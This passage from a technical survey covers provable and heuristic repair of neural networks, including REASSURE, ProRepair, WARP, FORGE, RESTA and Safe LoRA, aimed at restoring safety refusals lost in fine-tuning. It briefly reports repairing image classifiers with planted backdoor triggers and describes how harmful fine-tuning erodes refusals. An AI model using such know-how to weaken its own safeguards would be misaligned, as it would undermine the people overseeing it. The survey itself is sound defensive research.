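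3. Write each requirement as a linear inequality, $A_x\,(N(x) + J_x\Delta) \le b_x$.
4. Give the inequalities to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for problems of this kind. It returns the $\Delta$ with the smallest total change or the smallest maximum change, whichever the user asked for.

In the small example, the network outputs −0.5 at $x = 0.5$, where the specification requires a value between −1 and −0.8. At $x = 1.5$ it outputs −1, where the value must be between −0.2 and 0. The solver changes two weights, by 0.6 and about 1.13, and the outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, both on the edge of their allowed ranges. Minimal repairs typically produce outputs on the edge, which is a good reason to build a margin into the requirements.

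The method also works with curved activation functions. In that case, the value channel replaces each function with its tangent line at the point the activation channel has reached.

If the solver finds no solution, this proves that no change to the chosen layer of the value channel meets the specification. Changing a different layer, or several layers together, might still work. So might an ordinary change to the same layer that also moves the boundaries between pieces. A failed attempt at fine-tuning proves even less, because other training settings might have succeeded.

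### From listed inputs to whole regions

The same approach can cover infinitely many inputs if the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. Such a network divides its input space into linear regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. Changes to the value channel don't move the borders of these regions.

A specification may cover a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape such as a line segment or a polygon. The linear regions divide it into smaller polytopes. A linear function maps the corners of a polytope to the corners of its image. If the permitted set is also a polytope and every corner lands in it, everything between the corners does too. A requirement on infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to one on a finite number of corners, called key points.

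For example, suppose that the small network must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. Two of its straight pieces meet at 1, so the four key points are 0.5, 1.5, and 1 counted once for each piece, because the repaired pieces may no longer meet there. Changing one weight by −0.2 is enough to meet the requirement.

The number of linear regions can grow very quickly with the number of input dimensions, so the experiments used lines and flat slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried three repairs:

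- **Unusual photographs.** SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, recognized only 18.6% of 752 photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. The method could correct all 752 by changing any one of seven layers. It ran out of time on an eighth and proved that two others had no repair. With the best layer, the repair took eight and a half minutes and cost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752, but it cost 13.4 to 15.4 points and took between 82 minutes and two and a half hours.
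- **Digits in fog.** The specification required a digit classifier to be right for every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. One hundred such lines produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 62.4% and cost 2.4 points on clear ones. One fine-tuning run did better on foggy images, at 79.5%, and cost 3.2 points, but it guaranteed nothing about the rest of each line. With a different training setting, fine-tuning cost 31.4 points.
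- **Collision avoidance.** The network had 13,350 weights and five inputs, and it violated a known safety property. The method repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and broke none of 5,466 inputs that had been right. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the violations but broke 650 of the correct inputs.

The collision-avoidance test also showed a limitation that matters for chat models. The safety property allowed either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program cannot express "either this or that", so for each key point the researchers chose the one that the faulty network already scored higher. A refusal can begin in many acceptable ways, so a repairer would also have to choose one opening for each prompt. A "no solution" result would then apply only to the chosen openings.

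### Adding a patch instead of changing weights

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, by Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, presents REASSURE, a method for repairing ReLU networks without changing their original weights. REASSURE adds a small extra network that corrects the output in the linear region containing the faulty input and has almost no effect elsewhere.

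The patch has two parts. One is a linear correction $p(x)$, which a linear program chooses so that the corrected output is right throughout the region and moves as little as possible. The other is a support network $g(x)$, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. Writing $\sigma$ for the ReLU, the patch is:

$$h(x) = \sigma\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \sigma\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

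$K$ is an upper bound on $|p(x)|$. Suppose that $K$ is 2 and the correction $p(x)$ at some input is −0.5. If the input is inside the region, $g$ is 1 and the two $K$ terms cancel. The formula gives $\sigma(-0.5) - \sigma(0.5) = -0.5$, which is the full correction. If the input is well outside the region, $g$ is 0 and the formula gives $\sigma(-2.5) - \sigma(-1.5) = 0$. The patch fades out across a thin border between the two, and a larger value of the parameter $\gamma$ makes this border thinner.

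Fu and Li prove three properties. The method is sound, so the repaired network always meets the specification. It is also complete, so a patch always exists. Repair with decoupled networks is not complete because it can only reuse features that the network already computes, whereas a patch adds a new correction. The third property limits side effects. If $\gamma$ is large enough, linear regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighboring regions that met the specification still meet it. The theorem does not give a value for $\gamma$, and Fu and Li leave finding one to future work. In neighboring regions, the theorem also does not protect behavior that the specification doesn't cover.

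In tests on a small collision-avoidance network, REASSURE and a decoupled network each repaired the same 87 faulty regions. Accuracy was 97.9% before the repair, 97.8% after repair with REASSURE, and 85.6% after repair with the decoupled network. When the decoupled network repaired only 20 of the regions, it made 8% of a set of correct regions incorrect, while REASSURE damaged none.

The patches make the network larger, however. Each one added 66 parameters on average, so 87 would add about 5,700 to a network that started with around 3,000. The decoupled network is only twice the size of the original, however many faults it repairs. For larger networks, REASSURE can keep the patch smaller by starting it at an inner layer, but the guarantee about side effects then applies to the features at that layer rather than to the inputs.

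A more serious problem is that such precise patches barely improve the network's behavior on other inputs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, compare REASSURE to a look-up table. When they used it to correct 100 distorted images of digits for each of 15 kinds of distortion, average accuracy on other distorted images rose only from 75.3% to 75.4%. A patch for one wording of a forgery request would probably not change the model's response to most other wordings.

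### Searching for counterexamples

Another approach, counterexample-guided repair, avoids working out every corner or region in advance. It uses a verifier, a program that either proves that a network meets its specification or returns a counterexample, meaning an input on which the network fails. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the repairer adds it to a list and finds the best weights that are correct on the whole list. These steps repeat until the verifier proves that the repaired network meets its specification.

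Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the full problem as:

$$\min_{\theta}\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\text{Sat}}(N_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

$X$ is the region that the specification covers. The function $f_{\text{Sat}}$ is zero or more when an output is acceptable and negative when it is not. $J$ is whatever the repairer wants to keep low, such as the training loss or the distance from the old weights. Each round solves this problem for the finite list of counterexamples found so far. If the process ends, its answer is optimal for the full problem as well. The list imposes fewer conditions than the full specification does, so an optimum for the list that happens to satisfy everything cannot be beaten. (If each round finds only a local optimum, the final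 answer is a local optimum too.)

Nobody has proved that the process always ends for neural networks, even when the region is bounded. Boetius and colleagues prove that it ends for linear models and for single neurons if the verifier returns the worst counterexample each time. They also construct cases in which it never ends, for example with an unbounded region.

In one very simple case, a model computes $\theta - x$, and the output must not be negative for any $x$ between 0 and 1. The smallest correct $\theta$ is 1. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, the repair is finished in one step. But a verifier may return any counterexample, so it could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each round raises $\theta$ just enough to fix the latest failure, so $\theta$ never reaches 1/2 and the repair never finishes.

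In repairs of a digit classifier and several collision-avoidance networks, accepting the first counterexample usually took less time than searching for the worst one, although it often needed more rounds. Repair of the digit classifier was considerably faster when a quick attack program looked for failures first and the verifier ran only after the attack found no more. The attack program can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. Using the two in the same order would make sense for a language model, since finding failing prompts takes much less computation than proving that there are none left.

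### ProRepair

The most capable of these methods is ProRepair, which Ma and colleagues published in 2025. It searches for counterexamples and retrains the network's earlier layers, which turn an input into features, without changing the last few layers. Decoupled networks and their successor APRNN, a 2023 method that keeps the network's original architecture, usually adjust those last layers instead.

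To repair a single faulty input, ProRepair searches near the input's current features for a small "proxy box" of features. The later layers must provably give the right answer everywhere in the box. To prove this, a verifier bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, which gives guaranteed limits on the output. If the proof fails, ProRepair moves the box toward features that seem better and tries again. It then trains the early layers until the faulty input's features land inside the box. Because the later layers haven't changed, the answer must be right.

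For a region, ProRepair adds a loop:

1. It computes limits on the output over the whole region and uses them to pick the input that looks worst.
2. If the network really fails on that input, ProRepair repairs it as above.
3. It checks the whole region again. If the proof still fails, it cuts the region in half along the dimension that seems to matter most. The limits are tighter on smaller pieces, so real failures are easier to find and proofs are easier to complete.
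4. It stops when every piece has a proof, or gives up after 10,000 pieces.

ProRepair is therefore sound but not complete, because it returns only networks that meet the specification but may return nothing.

In its most impressive test, ProRepair repaired all 36 collision-avoidance networks that violated a certain safety property. Each repair took between 1 and 21 seconds. APRNN repaired only 8, even though the researchers had first divided the input space into more than 500 parts for it. APRNN must also process every corner of a region, and a box with 16 dimensions already has 65,536 corners. One such repair took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. ProRepair doesn't enumerate corners, and it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts on regions with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a digit image, although each pixel was allowed to change by only 0.001.

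The verifier limits the size of the networks that ProRepair can repair. According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers of this type can handle networks with about 100,000 neurons, and ProRepair has to call one many times. Verification takes much more computation for transformers, the architecture that language models use.

The researchers also tested ProRepair on planted triggers, which are closer to the problem of tampered language models. They took image classifiers that misread any picture containing a secret pattern and gave ProRepair 50 such pictures for each classifier. It corrected all 50 each time and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 2 points on average. The proof covered only those 50 pictures, not every picture with the pattern. On other pictures with the pattern, the repaired classifiers' accuracy ranged from 29% to 98%, depending on the dataset, the network and the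 type of trigger.

### What counts as a small repair

All of these methods try to limit what else changes, but they mean different things by a small repair.

| Method | What it minimizes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled networks | The weight changes in one layer | The output on almost any input |
| REASSURE | The largest change in the output on any input | Outputs in the patched region and its border |
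| Counterexample-guided repair | Any measure the repairer chooses | Anything the measure leaves out |
| ProRepair | Nothing provably, though it looks for a box close to the current features | The features of almost any input |

The smallest weight change depends on how size is measured. In the three-weight example, the least-squares repair was $(1/3, 4/3, 5/3)$. If we minimize the total of the absolute changes instead, one of the best repairs is $(0, 0, 3)$, which changes only the weight for forgery. Minimizing the largest single change gives $(1/2, 3/2, 3/2)$. For the unlisted question about spotting a forgery, these repairs make the gap +1/3, 0 and +1/2 respectively, so none of them keeps the model clearly willing to answer. The repair $(-1, 0, 3)$ does, so it changes the model's behavior less, even though it is larger than the smallest of the three by every measure. Its length is about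 3.16, compared with 2.16 for the least-squares repair.

The smallest repair also depends on which layers may change. Refaeli and Katz give a toy network in which the smallest repair to a single layer has size 2.21, and changing two layers reduces this to 2.11. They prefer the smaller repair because they expect it to disturb the network less. But that repair includes a change of 0.01 to an early weight, which moves an inner value from 10 to 0 because the next layer multiplies the difference by 1,000. Large networks also pass signals through many layers, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect.

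*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* addresses this by minimizing the original training loss and, secondarily, the size of the weight change. This is closer to what a repairer wants, but it requires some of the original training data and enforces the safety condition only on sampled inputs. *WARP*, which extends provable repair to transformers, still minimizes the weight change and relies on its preservation set to maintain the model's other behavior.

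REASSURE's measure is the most direct, since it limits changes in the output itself. It also confines them to a small part of the input space, which is ideal when the fault is confined to one place. Lost refusals need a repair that spreads, because a repaired chat model should refuse a forgery request even in wordings that nobody has listed. But the repair should not extend to the question about spotting a forgery. No general measure of size determines where that boundary lies, so the repairer has to mark it with examples on both sides, such as the fourth prompt in the three-weight example.

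## Extending provable repair to transformers

Most of the methods above need a piecewise linear network, but transformers are not piecewise linear and are far larger than the networks in those experiments. Researchers have worked around this by changing a single layer near the end of the model and proving the repair only for a list of inputs. This works for image and text classifiers, but repairing models that generate text raises further problems.

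### Why the earlier methods fail

Attention lets each token in a transformer use information from other tokens. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies two lists of numbers to get a score. A function called softmax uses exponentials to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each token receives an average of the others' information, weighted by these shares. Normalization steps also divide each list of numbers by a measure of its size. These operations all produce curves, so the input space does not divide into linear regions.

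If a network has no linear regions, checking the corners of a shape proves nothing about the points between them, and a REASSURE patch has no region to apply to. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (2024), Nawas, Tao and Thakur rule out REASSURE for transformers that classify images because these models have nonlinear activation functions. They also say APRNN can repair only the last layer of such a model.

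Approximating the curves with short straight pieces would restore the regions, but there would be far too many regions. A network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ on/off combinations of those units, and each layer of even a small transformer typically has about 3,000 nonlinear units for every token.

### A search over weights on top of a search over inputs

Verification is already hard for ReLU networks. Finding an input that breaks a specification is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check but may take exponentially long to find. Repair adds a second search. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, write the two problems as:

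$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Verification:}\quad & \forall x:\ C_{\text{in}}(x) \Rightarrow C_{\text{out}}(f_w, x) \\
\text{Repair:}\quad & \exists \hat{w}\ \forall x:\ C_{\text{in}}(x) \Rightarrow C_{\text{out}}(f_{\hat{w}}, x)
\end{aligned}
$$

$C_{\text{in}}$ describes the inputs the specification covers, and $C_{\text{out}}$ describes the acceptable outputs. Verification takes the weights $w$ as given, while repair looks for new weights $\hat{w}$ that produce acceptable outputs for every covered input.

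There is no quick way to check a proposed repair, because confirming it means solving a whole verification problem. Problems with this structure belong to a class called $\Sigma_2$. Even a computer that always guessed the right weights would need a perfect verifier to confirm them. Unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, the hardest problems in this class cannot be solved with any reasonable number of calls to a verifier.

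Cohen and Stricman state that repair is one of these hardest problems, but they do not prove it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives $\Sigma_2$ as the upper bound when weights come from a finite grid. Real-valued weights lead to a different class because unknown weights in one layer multiply values that depend on unknown weights in earlier layers, which makes the conditions polynomial. Both results assume piecewise linear networks, so neither covers a transformer.

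Exact methods run into these limits even on small networks. Cohen and Stricman could repair networks with up to a few hundred parameters. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) repaired a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, but had to stop the solver after ten hours and use the best solution it had found.

Repair becomes manageable for larger models if we settle for requirements on a list of inputs, which removes the "for every $x$", and change only one layer, which removes the products of unknown weights. If that layer is the last one, each requirement is a linear inequality, as in the three-weight example.

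### Repairing the last layer of an image classifier

Nawas and colleagues made both concessions in PRoViT, which repairs vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The standard linear program for repairing the last layer has one variable per weight and 999 constraints per photograph, one for each wrong label. On a computer with 384 GB of memory, this program took almost eight hours for 700 photographs and ran out of memory on larger sets.

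PRoViT changes only the weights that produce the scores of labels in the repair set. If the repair set contains only traffic lights and street signs, the other 998 scores can't change, so the highest of them is a known constant. One constraint requires the correct label's score to exceed this constant, and another requires it to exceed the other editable label's score. Repair on the 700 photographs, which had 14 different labels, then took 261 seconds, and repair on 2,000 photographs took 24 minutes. The larger repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.12 percentage points. On similar photographs outside the repair set, accuracy rose by about 12 points.

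The advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 400 labels, a repair of 2,000 photographs took 42 hours on a more powerful computer. The method also works better on some architectures than others. On ResNet152, an older type of image classifier, similar last-layer repairs lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 points. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

They also tried one round of fine-tuning before the linear program. This lost slightly more accuracy on ordinary photographs but usually corrected more of the similar ones. The combination may not work for language models, however. According to *WARP*, a solver step after fine-tuning systematically destroys the improvement on unseen inputs in text transformers.

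### PRoViT compared with a heuristic search

*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, July 2026) provides no proofs. It looks for weights connected to neurons that behave differently on inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, and that respond strongly to the latter. It selects 472 weights from the last block of a vision transformer. An evolutionary search then tries many settings of these weights, combines the better ones and keeps those that correct the errors with the least damage.

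In tests on 18 types of error, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors on unseen images (range 14.4% to 95.2%). It also made the model misclassify an average of 1.5% of the images it had previously classified correctly (maximum 5.7%). Each type of error had 8 to 42 test images, while the model had classified about 9,000 others correctly, so an average repair fixed about 15 images and introduced errors on about 130. A repair that made a chat model newly refuse 1.5% of harmless requests would cause a similar problem, since most requests are harmless.

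The researchers ran three variants of PRoViT on the same errors:

| PRoViT variant | Targeted errors repaired | Correct images broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 1% more | 22% more | 90% more |
| Fine-tuning until every listed image is right | 10% more | 20% more | 84% less |
| One round of fine-tuning, then the linear program | 5% more | 20% fewer | 51% more |

The figures are average changes relative to RepTran. The pure linear program exceeded the 1,800-second time limit on 5 of the 9 error types in the 200-label dataset, so its averages exclude those. The combined variant repaired more and broke less than RepTran, and its only disadvantage was that it was slower.

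Ishimoto and colleagues nevertheless describe the combined variant as the more aggressive method. They counted the images that only one method broke in all five runs, and found 525 for the combined variant and 137 for RepTran. But RepTran's search is random, so it may break different images in each run, which this count would miss. The comparison also applied PRoViT to the last block's feed-forward layers, whereas its designers use it on the last layer, so the results are little evidence of how it performs there.

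### A quadratic program for an inner layer

A repairer has much less freedom in the last layer of a text classifier. In a version of the language model BERT that labels reviews as positive or negative, that layer has only two rows of 768 weights, which is few for correcting a hundred different errors. *WARP*, published in April 2026, instead repairs the layer before the last, which has 768 × 768 weights.

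All the attention layers come earlier and do not change. Each text therefore reaches the repaired layer as a fixed list of numbers $v$, and the rest of the model is short:

$$s = W_c\,\sigma(Wv + b) + b_c$$

$W$ is the weight matrix to repair, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $s$ contains the logits of the labels. The last layer's weights $W_c$ and the constants $b$ and $b_c$ stay fixed during the repair. The method works as follows:

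1. It calculates each text's logit gap, $s_y - s_c$, where $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is its strongest competitor.
2. It estimates how the gap would respond to a change $\Delta W$. The input to $\sigma$ changes by exactly $\Delta W v$. Replacing $\sigma$ with its tangent at the current point gives $\text{gap}(W + \Delta W) \approx \text{gap}(W) + (w_y - w_c)^\top J\,\Delta W v$. Here $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the rows of $W_c$ for the two labels, and $J$ holds the slopes of $\sigma$.
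3. It restricts $\Delta W$ to the two strongest output directions of the current matrix, which leaves a few thousand numbers to choose at most. If $\beta$ lists these numbers, the estimated change in the gap is a weighted sum, $a_i \cdot \beta$ for text $i$ in the repair set and $p_j \cdot \beta$ for text $j$ in the preservation set.
4. It solves a quadratic program, which is like a linear program but minimizes a sum of squares.
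5. It updates $W$, recalculates the gaps and tangents, and repeats the process until every text in the repair set has the required gap.

The quadratic program is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\beta,\,\xi}\quad & \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i \\
\text{subject to}\quad & a_i \cdot \beta + \xi_i \ge \gamma_s - \text{gap}_i && \text{for each text } i \text{ in the repair set} \\
& p_j \cdot \beta \ge \gamma_h - \text{gap}_j && \text{for each text } j \text{ in the preservation set} \\
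& \xi_i \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\lambda$ set the penalties for large changes and unfinished repairs. The variable $\xi_i$ lets a repair fall short in one round, but the preservation constraints allow no shortfall. The experiments used required gaps of $\gamma_s = 1$ for repairs and $\gamma_h = 0.3$ for preserved texts.

A small example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the gap depends on a single weight $w$ as $4\tanh(w) - 2$, where tanh is the S-shaped activation function in BERT's repaired layer. At $w = 0$ the gap is −2 and the slope is 4, so the tangent at that point reaches 1 at $w = 0.75$, but the true gap there is 0.54. A second tangent brings the gap to 0.95 and a third to 0.999. In the experiments, the program needed four to six rounds.

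Sometimes the layer has so little influence on the gap that the quadratic program is hard to solve. The method therefore starts with up to 30 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on eight other examples and keeps the version whose gaps respond most strongly to changes in the weights. The preservation set uses the labels that the model gives after this fine-tuning, so the constraints do not protect anything the fine-tuning changed.

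### What is proved and what is checked afterwards

The guarantee for the repair set comes from the stopping rule. After each round, the program measures the true gaps and reports success only when all of them reach the target. If it succeeds, every listed repair is certain, but the theorem does not show that the program will succeed.

The preservation guarantee holds only to first order, because the quadratic program constrains the tangent estimate of the gap, not the gap itself. The stopping rule also does not check the preserved texts. When the researchers measured them afterwards, 14 of 800 had missed the required margin in one BERT test, and 2 of 800 had missed it in a test of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. All of these texts kept their labels, so the damage was slight, but a repairer who needs certainty should include the preservation set in the stopping rule.

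The method also gives each repaired text a certified radius:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\text{gap}_i}{2L}, \qquad L = \|W\|_2\,\|W_c\|_2$$

$\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. The activation functions in these models never increase the difference between two inputs, so $L$ limits how fast the logits can change as $v$ moves. According to the paper's proof, the gap shrinks by at most half within the radius. However, the difference between two logits can change $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as $L$ allows, so the gap could shrink by as much as 71%. It would still be positive, so the label cannot change.

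The proof covers infinitely many values of $v$, but these are not texts. The researchers compared the certified radius with 1,207 new attack texts, which are reviews altered to mislead a classifier. For DistilBERT, only 5 of them came within 20 times that radius of a repaired text, and the median distance was 37 times the radius. The certificate therefore covers almost nothing an attacker would write. The repaired model still classified 69% of these texts correctly in testing, but the proof does not guarantee that result.

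### Results on BERT and DistilBERT

In the tests, the model had to decide either whether a review is positive or negative or whether one sentence follows from another (entailment). Each repair set contained attack texts that the model had misclassified.

| Task and model | Texts repaired | Accuracy on new attacks | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 108 of 108 | 22.3% → 69.0% | 98.2% → 91.4% |
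| Reviews, BERT | 105 of 105 | 23.2% → 64.7% | 98.5% → 92.7% |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 47 of 47 | 37.4% → 44.1% | 99.2% → 83.8% |
| Entailment, BERT | 50 of 50 | 39.3% → 47.9% | 99.0% → 86.2% |

The repairs clearly helped against new attacks on reviews. They helped much less on entailment, where the repaired models still scored below 50% on new attacks. General accuracy fell by 6 to 15 points, even though every text in the preservation set kept its label. LoRA fine-tuning of the same layer kept general accuracy at 97% or higher but repaired only 46% to 92% of the listed texts.

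A larger preservation set made the repaired DistilBERT more accurate on ordinary reviews but less accurate on new attacks. Without one, it got only 0.8% of ordinary reviews right, which means it reversed nearly all of its labels. Accuracy was 52.9% with 50 preserved texts, 91.4% with 800 and 95.8% with 2,400. Over the same range, accuracy on new attacks fell from 79.5% to 64.3%. The equivalent failure in a chat model would be learning to refuse everything, and a few dozen harmless prompts would probably not be enough to prevent it.

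### The size of the problem for a chat model

A chat model's last layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, so it gives the repairer plenty of freedom. The difficulty is its size. Suppose that the model has 128,256 tokens and that the list of numbers reaching its last layer has 4,096 entries, as in the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. The last layer then has:

$$128{,}256 \times 4{,}096 = 525{,}336{,}576 \text{ weights}$$

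For a chosen token to rank first at one position in a text, it must score higher than 128,255 others. At 1,000 positions, or roughly two pages of text, this takes 128,255,000 constraints. Each constraint compares two rows and so involves 8,192 weights. Written out in full, the constraints would contain about a trillion coefficients and take up 8.4 terabytes. The problem has over 180 times as many constraints as the 700-photograph repair, the largest that the standard linear program could handle.

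Several shortcuts make the problem smaller:

| Approach | Numbers to choose | Constraints at 1,000 positions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the whole layer | 525,336,576 | 128,255,000 | Nothing |
| Edit only the rows of 10 wanted tokens | 40,960 | 10,000 | The ability to lower the scores of other tokens |
| Allow only rank-4 changes | 16,384 | 128,255,000 | Most possible repairs, perhaps including every one that works |
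| Compare with 30 competitors at each position | 525,336,576 | 30,000 | The proof that the wanted token wins |

PRoViT saves computation by editing only a few rows, which suits refusals because most of them begin with one of a handful of tokens. This also reduces the computation needed for preservation, since each preserved position needs only one constraint per edited token. But the repair can then favor "I" over "Sure" only by raising the score of "I", which may also rise at positions not listed for preservation.

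The shortcut with 30 competitors can still provide a proof if the repairer adds competitors as needed. After each solution, a program can quickly calculate all 128,256 logits at every position, add any token that still beats the wanted one, and solve the problem again. Because the vocabulary is finite, this process always ends, either with a correct repair or with a proof that none exists. In the worst case, it has to add most of the tokens.

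### From one label to a whole answer

Even with unlimited memory, a repairer using a linear or quadratic program would have to choose one opening for a refusal, although many are acceptable. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a review has only one correct label. *WARP* acknowledges that the margin may need a new definition for generated text.

The generated text also changes as the repair proceeds. Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so if a repair changes the third token of an answer, every later position has different preceding text and different activations. Constraints that the repairer calculated for the old answer may still hold exactly, but they apply to text the model no longer writes.

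Editing an inner layer makes this worse because it changes the model's internal numbers for every token in the prompt and the answer, and attention in later layers mixes them. Editing only the last layer avoids this difficulty. If the preceding text is the same, the list $h$ that reaches the last layer doesn't change, so the logit gap is exactly linear in that layer's weights. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, the repairer must first give the last layer its own copy of the matrix, or the edit will also change $h$.

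FORGE, which the developers of WARP published in October 2026, repairs generated text in this way. It replaces the margin over all other tokens with a margin over tokens known to be bad:

1. It generates a text by always picking the top token, and a toxicity classifier scores the text as it grows. FORGE stops at the first point where the score exceeds 0.1.
2. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the toxicity.
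3. It tries the 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones. The acceptable token with the highest logit becomes the wanted token.
4. It solves a quadratic program that puts the wanted token at least 0.1 above the leading toxic ones. Other constraints protect earlier repairs and a set of neutral texts. The change has rank 4, and the program has only several hundred constraints.
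5. It generates the whole text again and undoes the change if the toxicity score has risen by more than 0.02. Otherwise it moves on to the next toxic position.

Hsu and colleagues repaired five models with up to 3 billion weights, using only a few dozen prompts, and tested the repaired models on 1,886 other prompts. Average toxicity fell by 71% to 90%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 20%. Full fine-tuning on the same prompts raised perplexity fivefold in the mildest case and almost 300-fold in the worst.

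These results are encouraging, but the guarantees are limited. The quadratic program guarantees only that the wanted token scores higher than certain toxic tokens, so the model could still choose a token outside the comparison. The check on the whole text is also loose. FORGE makes up to 15 changes for each prompt, and each could raise the toxicity score by 0.02 without breaking the rule, for a total rise of 0.3. The check also covers only the text that the model generates by always picking the top token, whereas chat services usually sample at random.

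FORGE would have to be adapted to restore lost refusals. A toxicity classifier detects insults and slurs but may miss polite instructions for forging a signature, so FORGE would need a judge that can recognize harmful help in an unfinished answer. Replacing one token can steer a sentence away from a slur, but a refusal has to replace the whole answer. To keep the refusal from being only a few tokens deep, FORGE would also need constraints at many points inside harmful answers. Constraining 100 positions in each of 100 answers, and comparing the wanted token with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at each position, would take about 1.28 billion constraints.

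## Patching weights from a reference model

The repairs described so far solve for new weights. A quicker approach takes the correction from another checkpoint of the same model, often by restoring some of the changes that safety training made. This usually takes seconds or minutes, even for a model with billions of weights. However, it provides no proof that the patched model will refuse anything.

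The methods below start with one that changes every weight and end with one that changes none.

### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe the simplest patch, RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning adds two things to the aligned weights, a useful shift $\delta_{\text{task}}$ and a loss of safety:

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

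Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety vector and $\lambda$ is the amount of safety lost. RESTA adds the vector back with a strength $\gamma$:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

If $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$, the repair is perfect. But nobody knows $\lambda$, and fine-tuning may also damage safety in ways the vector doesn't capture.

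To get the safety vector for RESTA, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the resulting unsafe model's weights from the original's. Subtracting the base model from the chat model would be a more obvious method, but that difference also contains everything the model learned about being helpful. RESTA needs the aligned model and a small harmful dataset, and it outputs a complete set of new weights. The same vector can repair many models fine-tuned from the same original.

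In the 2024 tests, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets and repaired the resulting models with $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout. On 550 harmful questions, the repair reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% in models tuned with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% in fully fine-tuned models, compared with 2.2% for the original model. The 100 questions used to make the twin came from the same 550, so these results probably overstate the benefit, but the improvement on a separate set of questions was similar. The improvement was smaller in Vietnamese, where 27.4% of the LoRA models' answers were still unsafe after repair, compared with 10.2% for the original.

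RESTA can also set a random 30% of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and enlarge the rest to compensate before adding the vector. This lowered the share of unsafe responses from LoRA models by only about one more percentage point.

### Projecting an update onto an alignment subspace

Instead of adding anything, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, filter the fine-tuning update, and only in some layers. The method works as follows:

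1. For each layer, it calculates an alignment matrix $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$, usually from a developer's public chat and base models.
2. It builds a projection matrix, $\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. Multiplying an update $\Delta W$ by $\hat{C}$ keeps only the part that lies in directions along which alignment changed the weights.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $\hat{C}\Delta W$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
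4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat{C}\Delta W$. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

Suppose that $V$ has a single column, $(1, 1)$, and that $\tau$ is 0.6. The update $(3, 1)$ has the projection $(2, 2)$. The similarity between the two is 0.89, which is above $\tau$, so the method keeps the update. The update $(3, -1)$ has the projection $(1, 1)$. Their similarity is 0.45, which is below $\tau$, so the method replaces the update with $(1, 1)$.

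Safe LoRA needs two checkpoints but no data or training, and it outputs a modified LoRA update. To balance safety and usefulness well, it had to change about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For models trained only on harmful examples, *Safe LoRA* projected every layer. In one such test from 2024, the repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged a harm score of 1.06 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

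That score comes from a faster version of the method, which replaces the projection matrix with

$$C = \frac{V V^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

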